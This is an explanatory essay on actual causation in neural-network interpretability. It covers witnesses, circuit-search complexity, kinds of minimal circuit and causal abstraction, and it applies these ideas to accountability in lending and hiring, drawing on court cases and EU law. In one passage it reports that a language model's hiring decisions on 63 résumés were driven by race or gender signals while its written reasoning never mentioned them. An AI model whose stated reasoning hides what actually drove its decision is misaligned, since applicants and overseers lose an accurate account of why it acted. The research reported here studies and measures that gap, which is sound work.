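4. Choose a contrast value for each component, taken from a real input so that the component can actually have that value.
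5. Choose a candidate cause C and a witness W from the list. Run the original input again with C at its contrast values and W frozen at its saved values, and let everything else recompute. C passes if the outcome no longer occurs.
6. Repeat step 5 for every combination of C and W, starting with the smallest candidates, and reject any candidate that contains a smaller one that passed.

The remaining candidates are the actual causes, relative to the choices in steps 2 to 4.

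Showing that a single component is an actual cause can take very few runs. If GPT-2 small stops preferring "Mary" when the researcher noises head 9.9 and freezes the backups, then head 9.9 is an actual cause. She needs no further runs, because a single head has no smaller part. Showing that a head is not a cause takes far more computation, because she must show that no witness works, and the other 143 heads form about 10^43 possible witness sets. Testing a group of heads also takes a lot of computation, because she must rule out every witness for each smaller part of the group.

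### The size of the search

In each run, a researcher can change a component, freeze it or let it recompute, so n components allow up to 3^n combinations. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, that is about 5 × 10^68, far more than the 2 × 10^43 subsets of those heads. If the researcher tries k contrast values for each component instead of one, the number rises to (k + 2)^n.

A clever algorithm might not have to check every combination, so computer scientists measure difficulty by how quickly the time needed for the hardest cases must grow as variables are added. Under the 2015 definition, deciding whether a single event is a cause is NP-complete. Solving the equations once is enough to check a proposed witness, but no known algorithm can always find one in time that grows only as a fixed power of the number of variables. For a group of events, one must also prove minimality, meaning that no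 smaller part of the group has a witness. The 2005 definition is even harder to test, because its sufficiency condition requires checking many combinations of resets for each proposed witness.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, prove similar results for circuits in multi-layer perceptrons, treating each neuron as a component. One problem is to find a circuit below a given size that produces the network's output on one input when everything else is removed. Many versions of this problem are NP-hard, and some of the other problems they study belong to a harder class. Using a network with few layers doesn't remove the difficulty. For many of the problems, they also rule out efficient approximations, such as an algorithm that always returns a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one.

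These results concern the worst case, so they don't show that any particular trained network is hard to analyse. Adolfi and colleagues argue that experiments on real networks suggest the difficulty also arises in practice, since existing search methods often return circuits that don't behave like the full network. But a poor search method could return such circuits even when the problem is easy.

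### Testing fewer combinations

A researcher can shorten the search by starting from components whose role is already known. For example, Gong and colleagues looked for heads that gained importance once the name movers were removed. A researcher could use those heads as a witness and test the name movers in a handful of runs, but she would miss any witness outside that set.

She could instead run the full search on a small group of heads. The IOI circuit has 13 name movers, negative name movers and backups, which gives 3^13, or about 1.6 million, combinations. At 10,000 runs per second, testing them all on one sentence would take less than three minutes. Testing all 26 heads of the circuit would take about eight years, but testing only single heads as candidates, with every possible witness among the other 25, would take about a day.

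If such a search finds that a single head is a cause, that finding would still hold if she later added more components, because the same witness would still be available. A head that failed the test might pass once the witness can include an MLP. Findings of joint causes could also change, because a new witness might show that one member of the group is a cause by itself. She would also need to check that a successful run didn't depend on a combination of activations that no text produces.

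Greedy search takes far fewer runs, but its result depends on the order of removal, and the circuit it finds is usually minimal only in a weak sense.

### Four kinds of minimal circuit

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four senses of "minimal" and illustrate them with a toy network that has two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1. Its six components output b, a, a, a⊕b, a⊕b and 0, where ⊕ (exclusive or) gives 1 if exactly one of the two values is 1. The network combines all six outputs with ⊕. The two copies of a cancel each other, as do the two copies of a⊕b, so the result is always b. A circuit counts as faithful here if it also gives b for every input.

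| Kind of circuit | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular component breaks the circuit | All six components: the first is essential, but the sixth does nothing |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one component breaks the circuit | Components 1, 2 and 3, although removing 2 and 3 together does no harm |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks the circuit | Components 2 and 4 |
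| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | Component 1 |

Adolfi and colleagues proposed quasi-minimal circuits because they are easy to find. If a researcher removes components in a fixed order until none are left, the circuit is faithful at the start and unfaithful at the end, so some removal must cause the change. With 144 heads, binary search can find such a removal in about eight checks. Only one component of the resulting circuit is known to be essential, and an unknown number of the others may be useless.

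A single greedy pass needs one check per component. Repeating the passes until no single component can be removed gives a locally minimal circuit, but the number of checks can grow as the square of the number of components. Neither procedure guarantees a subset-minimal circuit unless faithfulness is monotonic, which means that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Adding a negative name mover can make a faithful circuit unfaithful if the circuit lacks the heads that outweigh it.

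### Circuits with provable guarantees

Researchers usually check a circuit on a sample of inputs, so it may fail on inputs they didn't try. Hadad and colleagues instead prove that the circuit's output stays within a set tolerance of the full network's output. They prove two guarantees. Input robustness covers every input within a small distance of a chosen set of inputs, with the components outside the circuit fixed at constant values. Patching robustness covers only the chosen inputs, but lets the outside components take any values they could have on inputs from a specified region. To prove either guarantee, they connect a copy of the circuit to the full network and use a verifier, a program that computes guaranteed bounds on the difference between the two outputs.

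Hadad and colleagues tested the method on small image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, circuits from an ordinary greedy search were robust to small changes in the input in 46.5% of cases, and on another dataset, TaxiNet, in 9.5%. Every circuit found with the verifier was robust. The verified CIFAR-10 circuits were slightly larger, averaging 19.2 image filters compared with 16.5, but each took about 50 minutes to find instead of a fraction of a second. They acknowledge that current verifiers are of limited use for state-of-the-art models.

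They also prove that requiring both guarantees can make faithfulness monotonic, so that a single greedy pass produces a subset-minimal circuit. This holds if the patching region includes the input region and if any mixture of activations from different inputs could also arise from a single input. The second condition is hard to meet. In the circle example from Grant and colleagues, mixing two natural activations gave a point that no input produces.

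Hadad and colleagues call a group of components a blocking set if removing it makes the network unfaithful. When faithfulness is monotonic, a smallest circuit is a smallest set that shares at least one component with every blocking set. In the earlier example of three components with a ceiling, any one of A, B and C is enough for the answer "yes", so each is a smallest circuit by itself. The only blocking set contains all three, and it is also the joint cause under Halpern's definition.

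This link between blocking sets and causes doesn't hold in cases of preemption. In the backup example, B = 1 − P and the output is max(P, B). P alone is a faithful circuit for this input, but so is B alone, because B becomes active when a researcher ablates P. The blocking set is P and B together, while the actual cause is P alone, with B frozen at 0. So even if a researcher proved that a circuit was faithful and as small as possible, it might be the backup rather than the component that produced the answer.

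### Actual causes among a network's inputs

In *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026) carry out the complete search, including witnesses and minimality, but for a network's inputs instead of its components. The inputs must be yes-or-no features, and structural equations must describe how the features influence each other.

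In one example, a bank's network gives a loan applicant a risk score of 0.66, and a score of 0.5 or more counts as high risk. The applicant has a high income, high expenses, negative cashflow, no guarantor and no unsecured exposure. Without the high expenses, the score would be 0.41, so the high expenses are a but-for cause of the high-risk rating. Removing only the negative cashflow doesn't change the rating, because under the equations for this applicant, unsecured exposure then appears. But removing the negative cashflow while holding unsecured exposure at its actual value of "no" makes the applicant low risk, so the negative cashflow is also an actual cause, with the lack of unsecured exposure as its witness.

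The algorithm saves time by checking many witnesses at once. For each candidate cause, it leaves the roles of the other features undecided and computes guaranteed bounds on the score. It rejects the candidate if the score is certain to stay at 0.5 or above, and passes it if the score is certain to fall below 0.5. Otherwise, it picks one undecided feature and checks separately the case where that feature is frozen and the case where it is free.

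In the worst case, the number of combinations still grows as 3^n, where n is the number of features. With 28 features, there are about 2.3 × 10^13 combinations, but every test run finished within the three-minute limit, with a median time of 34.5 seconds. A third of the runs failed to finish with 30 features, and all of them failed with 34. An exhaustive search could handle only 20 features. The size of the network made little difference because the number of combinations depends on the number of features.

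Strobel and colleagues found more than one minimal cause in 68.7% of completed runs, exactly one in 13.0%, and none in 18.3%. They also applied the method to a network that selects which households in a US food assistance programme to check for benefit errors. When they ignored the influences between features, the median number of causes per household rose from 23 to 50, and 14.9% of the reported causes were spurious.

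Researchers can't directly apply this method to attention heads. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit are few enough for the method, but a head's activation is a list of continuous numbers, and useful bounds would have to hold through all the later layers of a transformer. Another limitation is that the method can identify an applicant's expenses as a cause of the rating, but not the part of the network that responded to them.

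### Many explanations of one small network

With enough computing power, the full procedure would give a definite list of one or more causes. Circuit research usually relies on looser criteria, which many competing explanations can meet. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted these explanations in networks small enough to search thoroughly.

Researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute "exclusive or". They found 85 circuits that gave the right answer on all the test data with the rest of the network removed. For each circuit, they found an average of 535.8 ways to read its neurons as logic gates. Suppose, for example, that a neuron's activation is 0, 1 or 2, depending on how many of its inputs are on. The neuron computes OR if both 1 and 2 count as "on", and AND if only 2 does.

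Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for places in the network that might implement them. They tested each possible match by swapping activations between inputs and checking whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms had perfect matches, 159 in total.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, so networks that have to do more may have fewer alternative explanations. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

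These counts are strong evidence against calling a circuit "the mechanism" just because it reproduces a behaviour, but weaker evidence against claims about actual causes. Two circuits can each be sufficient in isolation even if only one was responsible for the intact network's output, as with P and B. The different readings of a neuron are harder to dismiss, because a researcher who has shown that the neuron was a cause may still not know how to describe what it contributed.

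### Choosing the level at which to name a cause

Causal abstraction is a formal way to relate a simple description of a network to its detailed workings. The researcher proposes an algorithm with a few variables and a translation, τ, from the activations of certain components to the values of those variables. The algorithm is a correct abstraction if intervening and then translating gives the same result as translating and then intervening:

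τ(network's state with the components set to h) = algorithm's state with the variable set to τ(h)

If this holds for every intervention, the researcher can name the algorithm's variable as a cause, and the translation specifies which components make up that variable.

The S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit show why the choice of outcome matters. Suppose the algorithm represents these heads with one variable, the position of the repeated name. Given the patching results of Wang and colleagues, that variable is enough to predict which name ranks first on average. Explaining how far that name leads requires a second variable for the repeated name itself, because it also affected the lead.

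Abstraction can also simplify cases of redundancy. In the ceiling example, none of A, B and C is a but-for cause of the answer "yes". But "at least one of A, B and C is active" is a single higher-level variable, and setting it to "no" changes the answer. "The three components jointly caused the answer" and "the presence of some active component caused the answer" describe the same fact at different levels.

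This framework doesn't guarantee a unique answer, since all 159 matches that Méloux and colleagues found had passed a test based on it. They point out that full causal abstraction is stricter, because it requires the researcher to account for every part of the network, including the parts her explanation leaves out. They suggest that the stricter standard could eliminate some competing explanations.

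### Different circuits that do the same job

Some of the variety among circuits may come from the search method. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studied a copying task in five Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to recognise a repeated sequence of words and produce the word that had followed it. The researchers divided the words into four groups by how common they were, added a mixed group, and ran a greedy search three times for each group in each model, which gave 75 circuits.

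Circuits with different connections behaved alike. In the largest model, two circuits from the same word group shared only 38.5% of their combined connections, and two from different groups shared 36.6%. Yet a circuit performed about as well on words from another run as on those from its own. Connections that the search had selected for only one word group improved performance on the other groups 81% to 97% as much as on that group. Using the connections found for at least three of the five groups, instead of only those common to all five, closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap to the full circuits in every model except the smallest.

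Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the circuits implement the same computation. To check their tests, they trained small transformers to follow two different rules depending on a cue, and the tests correctly detected different mechanisms. They also swapped activations in the residual stream between word groups, and the output followed the inserted activation at least 94% of the time in all but the smallest model. This result is less informative because, by the later layers, the residual stream at the final position already contains the answer, regardless of which heads produced it.

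Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found that the size of the components also matters. They compared circuits for six tasks in five models, using either whole attention heads and MLPs or individual MLP neurons as components. For each task, they defined a shared circuit as the components that appeared in at least half of the single-prompt circuits.

| Measure, using the same search method | Heads and MLPs | Neurons |
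|---|---|---|
| Median share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's shared circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra loss of accuracy from ablating a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Circuits of heads and MLPs were consistent from prompt to prompt but hardly specific to the task. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of which were whole MLPs. Like the neurons that Yavuz found to give nearly the same signal for every capital city, these components may be necessary for an answer without explaining why the model chose it over another. Circuits of neurons were specific to their task but varied greatly between prompts. This variation makes it hard to describe how a model does a task in general, but it isn't a problem when explaining a single answer, since different neurons may have caused different answers.

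The two studies are compatible, because a search can select the same heads and MLPs each time while choosing different connections between them. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the usual circuit test hides these differences because it keeps every outgoing connection from a selected component, including those the search rejected. Keeping them raised the accuracy of one set of shared connections by as much as 85 percentage points.

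Li and Subramani also found that two search methods produced quite different circuits for the same task. At the level of heads and MLPs, these circuits shared only 23% of their combined components, whereas circuits that one method produced for two different tasks shared 56%. A researcher who names a component as a cause because it appeared in one circuit may therefore be reporting a feature of her search method.

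### Matching the claim to the evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many interpretability claims are stronger than the evidence for them. They use Judea Pearl's "ladder" of causal questions, whose three rungs they illustrate with a model that refuses harmful requests:

- Association: do certain activations predict that the model will refuse?
- Intervention: does changing those activations change how often it refuses?
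- Counterfactual: on this prompt, where the model complied, would a different activation have made it refuse?

Evidence from one rung of the causal ladder doesn't support a claim on a higher one. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and found that readers could interpret about half of them as stronger than the evidence supported. The share depends on how readers interpret verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some researchers may use without intending a causal claim.

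Joshi and colleagues place activation patching on the second rung of Pearl's causal ladder and say that counterfactual claims remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This is right for average effects, which don't establish what would have happened on a particular prompt. But it seems too pessimistic for a single run, because a researcher can repeat the run with only one component changed and see what the model would have done. They note that a counterfactual question also requires a decision about what to hold fixed, which the witness in Halpern's definition specifies. Claims about concepts such as honesty are harder to test, because the researcher must also show that the activations she changed represent that concept and nothing else.

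Joshi and colleagues add a second requirement, that the claim be identifiable. Evidence often supports several hypotheses equally well, and the researcher should then claim only what they have in common. For example, finding one circuit that is sufficient for an answer does not show that it is the only mechanism. How much she needs to identify depends on her purpose. Joshi and colleagues suggest that finding the right group of directions may be enough to steer a model towards a behaviour, while editing a particular piece of knowledge requires identifying individual variables.

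Others take the more pragmatic view that an explanation is good enough if it helps people predict or control the model. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on one set of prompts may not carry over to others unless the evidence rules out rival explanations that would fail on those other prompts. They cite methods that were used to detect concepts inside a model but stopped working when the data changed. The pragmatic view is reasonable if people can test the explanation under the conditions where they will use it, but riskier if they have to rely on it in untested situations.

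### When several descriptions can all be correct

Philosophers of science have long argued that one event can have several correct explanations, because people ask different questions about it or simplify it in different ways. "The signal about the repeated name caused the answer" and "the outputs of four attention heads caused the answer" can both be true if those outputs carry the signal. Méloux and colleagues accept this pluralism but tried to exclude it from their counts by comparing only explanations of the same behaviour that simplify the network in the same way.

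Even some of the explanations they call incompatible may be compatible when stated carefully. Two circuits can each be sufficient, and a neuron's activation can be above one threshold when either input is on and above a higher one when both are. The explanations conflict when someone claims that only one of the circuits performs the computation, or that later layers use only one of the thresholds.

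Interventions can test claims like these. If two descriptions predict different results for the same intervention, at least one is wrong. If they predict the same result for every intervention that both cover, choosing between them is a matter of convenience. In the backup example, P and B are each sufficient for the output, but if the output has only one cause in this run, the freezing test identifies P as that cause.

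## What attribution can show when someone must answer for a decision

When a bank or an employer uses a neural network to make a decision about a person, someone who demands "accountability" could be asking any of four questions. Patching a component provides direct evidence about only one, the question about the network's internal process. Using it to answer the others requires a further premise.

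| Question | What component evidence still needs |
|---|---|
| Which facts about the applicant drove the decision? | Proof that the component carried that fact, and not something correlated with it |
| Which internal process carried them? | Only the usual choices of outcome, contrast and witness |
| Would the decision have been the same without a forbidden factor? | Proof that the intervention removed all of the factor's influence and nothing else |
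| Which person or firm is answerable? | Proof of who controlled the system and what duties they had |

The answers can differ even in a system simple enough to need no neural network.

### A refusal that changing gender would not have prevented

Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, describe an invented lender, the Old Boys' Club Bank. The bank checks the credit of male applicants and rejects everyone else outright. Its policy fits in three equations, where each quantity is either true or false:

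check = male
failed = check and bad credit
loan = male and not failed

Alice, who has bad credit, applies for a loan and the bank refuses.

| Setting | Checked | Failed a check | Loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| What actually happened | No | No | No |
| Alice is a man | Yes | Yes | No |
| Alice has good credit | No | No | No |
| Alice is a man; "failed" held at "no" | Yes | No | Yes |
| Alice has good credit; "failed" held at "no" | No | No | No |

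Neither Alice's gender nor her credit passes the but-for test. If she had been a man, the bank would have refused her for failing the check, and if she had had good credit, it would still have refused her for being a woman. But Alice never failed a check. If a modeller holds that fact fixed and changes her gender, the bank grants the loan. Her gender is therefore an actual cause of the refusal, with the absence of a failed check as the witness. No witness makes her credit a cause. This is preemption, with gender in the role of Suzy's throw and credit in the role of Billy's.

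The bank could object that under its own rules, a man with bad credit would fail the credit check. That is a good answer to whether it would also have rejected a male Alice, but it doesn't change which fact drove the decision about the real Alice. The bank turned her away under a rule about gender, without checking her credit.

### What the scores measure

Real policies have exceptions, so Urbaniak and colleagues also give the bank less rigid rules. The bank checks 20% of women and 90% of men, and rejects anyone it doesn't check. Men who fail the check still get a loan 5% of the time, and women who pass it are refused 10% of the time.

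For cases like this they propose a score called probabilistic causal impact (PCI). To score Alice's gender, a computer repeats these steps many times:

1. It draws the chance events, such as whether the bank would check a given applicant.
2. It picks a random set of suspected causes that includes gender, and a random set of witnesses, which may be empty.
3. It works out the decision twice, once with the suspected causes at their actual values and once with them changed. The chance events and witnesses stay the same.
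4. It counts a success if the bank refuses in the first case and lends in the second.

The score is the share of successes, scaled by how often the random sets include gender. The table compares the score with two older measures. The probability of necessity is the chance that Alice would have received the loan if that feature alone had been different. SHAP takes the difference between a prediction and the average prediction and divides it among the input features.

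| Measure | Alice's gender | Alice's credit |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of necessity | 0.045 | 0.180 |
| SHAP | 0.107 | 0.174 |
| PCI without witnesses | 0.210 | 0.240 |
| PCI with "failed" as a possible witness | 0.263 | 0.199 |

Only the version with a witness ranks gender first. Urbaniak and colleagues still want credit to have a positive score, because Alice may have been among the few women whose credit the bank checks. That is reasonable if nobody knows whether she was, but suppose the bank's log shows that it never checked hers. Restricting their model to that case gives about 0.30 for gender and 0.19 for credit. Credit keeps nearly its whole score although it played no part in the decision, because the random sets often change credit and gender together, and credit gets part of the score when they succeed. A court would therefore be wrong to read 0.19 as credit's share of the cause.

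The ranking also depends on which witness the analyst offers. If "checked" replaces "failed" as the possible witness, the same model gives about 0.13 for gender and 0.16 for credit, so credit ranks first again. Under Halpern's definition, however, offering more witnesses can't remove gender from the list of single causes. Averaging over witnesses has a practical advantage, because in the scaling test an exhaustive search ran out of time at about 17 variables, while sampling continued to at least 73. But the two sides in a dispute can argue over which witnesses belong in the average.

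### Two networks with the same answers

The verdict on Alice relied on knowing about the credit check, an internal step. *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (Bertossi, 2026) describes a way to find causes using only a classifier's inputs and outputs. A feature counts as a cause if changing it changes the label, either on its own or after the analyst has changed other features that don't change the label by themselves. Its degree of responsibility follows Chockler and Halpern's original formula.

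In Alice's case, this method can't distinguish between her gender and her credit. She would get a loan only if she were a man with good credit, so changing either factor works only if the other changes too. Because each needs one other change, each has a degree of 1/2.

No test of inputs and outputs can always identify which factor caused a decision. Imagine two neural networks that both approve only men with good credit. The first checks gender first and stops if the applicant is a woman, while the second checks credit first and stops if it is bad. They give the same answer for every applicant, and both reject Alice, a woman with bad credit. But her gender preempted her credit as the cause in the first network, and the reverse happened in the second. Telling the networks apart requires a record of their intermediate steps. A bank that follows written procedures can log each step, but the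 only such record in a neural network is its activations. This is the best argument for looking inside.

### When a language model carries the forbidden factor

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked language models to decide which job applicants to interview. They gave the models the same résumés under different names and told them not to discriminate. In simple versions of the task, the models showed almost no bias. When the prompt described a real company or asked for only the top 10% of candidates, the models favoured Black over white applicants and women over men, with gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points.

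In one such setting, Karvonen and Marks found that changing the demographic signal changed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision on 63 résumés. If the model would give the same answers on a repeat run, the signal was a but-for cause of those decisions. This test did not require access to the model's internals. The model's written reasoning did not mention race or gender in any of the 63 cases.

For models whose internals they could reach, they also tried removing the signal. They fed each model synthetic texts about people of different races and genders, and took the difference between the groups' average activations as a direction, u. They then rescaled it and found the midpoint b between the two groups along it. While the model read a résumé, they replaced every activation v with

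v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

This moves the activation to the midpoint along each of the directions for race and gender and leaves the rest unchanged. It reduced the gaps to below 2.5 percentage points in every test, and usually to below 1.

The edit can provide evidence that swapping names can't. In another test, the résumés had no names, but some mentioned membership of an alumni group at Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, and others at Georgetown or Emory. The models favoured the résumés that mentioned Howard or Morehouse. An auditor can't find out why by swapping colleges, because colleges also differ in prestige and location. The edit reduced this gap too, even though its directions came from separate texts that gave demographic information through names or explicit statements. This is fairly good evidence that the models were responding to race and not only to the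 college.

It is weaker evidence that the direction encodes only race. A difference between averages picks up whatever differs between the two sets of texts, which may include more than race. Karvonen and Marks also found that setting the direction to zero, instead of to the midpoint, left Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

For any one applicant, the edit may also have left some of the factor's influence in place or changed something else. The side effects were small overall, since average acceptance rates in unbiased settings moved by at most 1.8 percentage points and MMLU scores fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. But a small gap between groups can hide decisions that changed in opposite directions. To say what the model would have decided about a particular person without the signal, someone has to run that person's résumé with the edit in place. Because the edit applies to every layer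 and every token, even a changed decision wouldn't show which component was responsible.

### Reading a small effect as innocence

In *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026) looked for the layer responsible for race's effect on a model's predictions. They used TabPFN, a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data, to predict whether a defendant would reoffend and whether a small child had a urinary infection. They measured how much the predictions changed when they changed a person's recorded race, then disabled one layer at a time to see how much of that effect disappeared.

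Disabling the most important layer removed only 1.6% of the effect of race, and the figures for all 12 layers add up to about 6% at most. Yet pushing the activations of that same layer away from the direction for race reduced the effect in seven of eight settings and increased it in the other.

An expert witness for the firm could report the 1.6% accurately and still give a court the impression that race hardly mattered. Anderson and colleagues describe a component with no patching effect as lying off the causal path, but that inference is unsafe when single removals account for so little of the whole effect. Successful steering at the layer doesn't prove that the bias originated there, just as successfully editing a fact doesn't show where the model stores it. Anderson and colleagues warn that their method does not certify a model as fair.

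### But-for causes in court

Courts have long had to decide which of these causal claims matter. The US Supreme Court's *Burrage v. United States* (2014) concerned the death of Joshua Banka, who had taken heroin with several other drugs. The law set a minimum sentence of 20 years for the dealer, Marcus Burrage, if death "results from" the heroin. Two medical experts testified that the heroin had contributed to the death, but neither could say that Banka would have lived without it. The trial judge told the jury that a contributing cause was enough.

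The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that the phrase requires a but-for cause, at least when the drug was not enough to kill by itself. Justice Scalia gave an example from baseball. If the first batter hits a home run and the team wins 1–0, the win resulted from the home run, but if the team wins 5–2, it didn't, even though the home run added to the score.

Most patching scores measure contributions like that home run in the 5–2 game. Head 9.9 adds to the average lead of "Mary" without deciding the result on a typical prompt, so under the rule in *Burrage* it would be a contributor and not a cause. The rule also excludes Jane, who gave the half dose in Dyrkolbotn's poisoning case, as a cause.

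The but-for test, applied strictly, would also excuse two people who each inflict a fatal wound at the same moment. Many courts therefore make an exception for causes that operate together when each alone would have been enough to produce the harm. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts* treats each of them as a cause, as the 2005 definition does with the two rocks. The US Supreme Court did not decide whether the exception applies to the drug law, because nobody had shown that the heroin alone would have killed Banka.

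The exception doesn't quite fit Alice, because her case didn't have two causes acting together. Her bad credit was a reason the bank could have used, but it played no part in the decision.

### The same-decision defence

American employment law has a rule for reasons of that kind. Suppose an employer treats job applicants as the bank treats borrowers, testing men's skills but rejecting women without a test. One of those women would have failed the test. The employer can argue that it would also have rejected a man with her skills.

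In *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989), the Supreme Court allowed a worker to show that discrimination was a motivating factor, after which the employer had to prove that it was not a but-for cause. Since Congress changed the statute in 1991, an employer is liable if race, sex, religion or national origin was a motivating factor. Proof that the employer would have made the same decision anyway no longer defeats the claim, but it rules out damages and an order to hire. The statutes on age discrimination and retaliation still require a but-for cause. A worker could therefore lose entirely if the employer used age instead of sex in the same way, even though the internal process was identical.

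Four of the justices in *Price Waterhouse* added that an employer could not rely on a legitimate reason that did not motivate it when it made the decision. By that standard, the employer who never gave the woman a test could not rely on the score she would have got. The condition separates a reason that motivated the decision from one that was merely available, as the witness does in Alice's case.

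Component evidence could help either side of such a dispute. If a firm neutralises its model's direction for gender and the model still rejects the applicant, the firm has some support for a same-decision defence. But the model may have switched to a backup component that responds to another sign of gender, such as membership of a women's club. The firm would also need evidence that the intervention blocked any such backup. Even then, the result would show what the model would have done without gender, not which reason produced the original rejection.

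### What explanation and proof European law requires

The EU Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) began when a mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known as CK because an automated credit assessment had rated her too low. The EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, gives people in her position a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The credit firm told her little more than that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight.

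An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought CK should receive the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that lead to the same value. He also wanted the firm to list scores from the six months before and after hers, so she could check the information.

The EU Court of Justice ruled that the firm must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of her data it used. A complex formula alone would not be enough, because most people couldn't understand it. If the firm believes the information includes a trade secret, an authority or court must weigh the firm's interests against the person's (MLex, *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says*, 2025).

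The court also suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have changed the result. This would be useful to many applicants but misleading to Alice, because the bank could truthfully tell her that changing her gender would have made no difference, and neither would changing her credit. The words "actually applied" point to a better answer, which is that the bank rejects women without a check. Giving that answer requires knowledge of the procedure but not a list of attention heads.

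Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation from the organisation that uses a high-risk system, for instance in hiring or credit scoring. It covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules that classify and regulate high-risk systems. The right depends on that classification, so a postponement could delay its practical effect even if Article 86's own date does not change.

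The 2024 Product Liability Directive deals with proof instead of explanation. It covers software, including AI systems, and applies to products that firms put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must normally prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but the directive eases this burden in several ways:

- A court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence once the claim is plausible. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
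- If the product was defective and the damage is of a kind typical of that defect, the court presumes the causal link.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court presumes the defect, the link or both, provided the claimant shows that they are likely.

The defendant can rebut each presumption. According to the directive's recitals, claimants don't have to explain how an AI system's characteristics make the causal link hard to prove. EU legislators evidently expected that people would often be unable to trace causes inside these systems, so they moved part of the burden to the firms that can trace them. The directive doesn't help Alice or CK, however, because it covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not discrimination or purely financial loss.

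### Responsibility and blame

None of these texts makes a component answerable for anything. A head can have a degree of responsibility of 1 for a decision, but it has no duties and can't compensate anyone. To get from a cause to a person, it helps to separate two ideas that Chockler and Halpern defined in *Responsibility and Blame*. Responsibility concerns what actually happened. Blame also depends on what the agent believed before acting:

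degree of blame = sum over possible situations of (probability of the situation × degree of responsibility in it)

Their example is a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has a live bullet, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death, and the others have 0. Each has a degree of blame of 1/10, because each thought there was one chance in ten that his shot would kill.

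Suppose an employer buys a hiring model and believes there is a 10% chance that race will decide a particular application. If race does decide it, using the model has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the rejection, and otherwise 0, so the employer's blame is 0.1. If an audit later finds that race did decide the case, the degree of responsibility is 1, but the blame for that rejection is still 0.1 because it depends on what the employer believed at the time. If the employer keeps using the model in the same way after the audit, its blame for the next rejection changes, because it can no longer claim a probability of 10%.

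A firm could try to keep its blame low by not testing its model. Chockler and Halpern point out that one can assess blame using the beliefs the agent should have had instead of its actual beliefs. Swapping the names on a few hundred résumés takes little effort, so an employer who never tried it has a weak excuse for thinking the risk was small. But a duty of care, rather than the formula, has to determine how much testing a firm owes the people it judges.

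Internal evidence may also help to divide blame between firms. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) reports that alignment training, which developers use to make a model behave as they want, moved the model's internal representation of disability towards lower odds of being hired and its representations of race and gender towards higher odds. If the harmful pattern arose in training, that is a reason to consider whether the developer is to blame. The employer may still be answerable for using the model without testing it.

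### Does accountability need internal causes?

One view is that nobody can properly answer for a decision without knowing what inside the system produced it. Its supporters can point out that a model's own explanations are unreliable, as with the 63 résumés, and that behavioural tests can miss problems. The models that Karvonen and Marks studied looked fair until the prompts became more realistic. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) reports that internal signals that influence hiring can differ between demographic groups even when the models' decisions don't directly show a difference.

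The opposing view is that behaviour, records and duties of care are enough to hold someone to account, as they are for companies and officials, whose brains nobody examines. Better tests of behaviour revealed the hiring bias, and changing the applicant's name was enough to identify the 63 individual cases. An internal difference that has not changed any decision may be a warning, but it has not harmed an applicant. Internal explanations can also be disputed, because several circuits can account for the same behaviour and each side could hire an expert who prefers a different one.

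The two networks that both refuse Alice are the hardest case for this second view, because no behavioural test can show which reason operated. But either network also refuses every woman with good credit, and a few test applications would reveal that, so a regulator could act against the lender without knowing which reason came first in Alice's case. The difference matters mainly when a rule depends on the reason that actually operated, as the condition in *Price Waterhouse* did and the phrase "actually applied" may.

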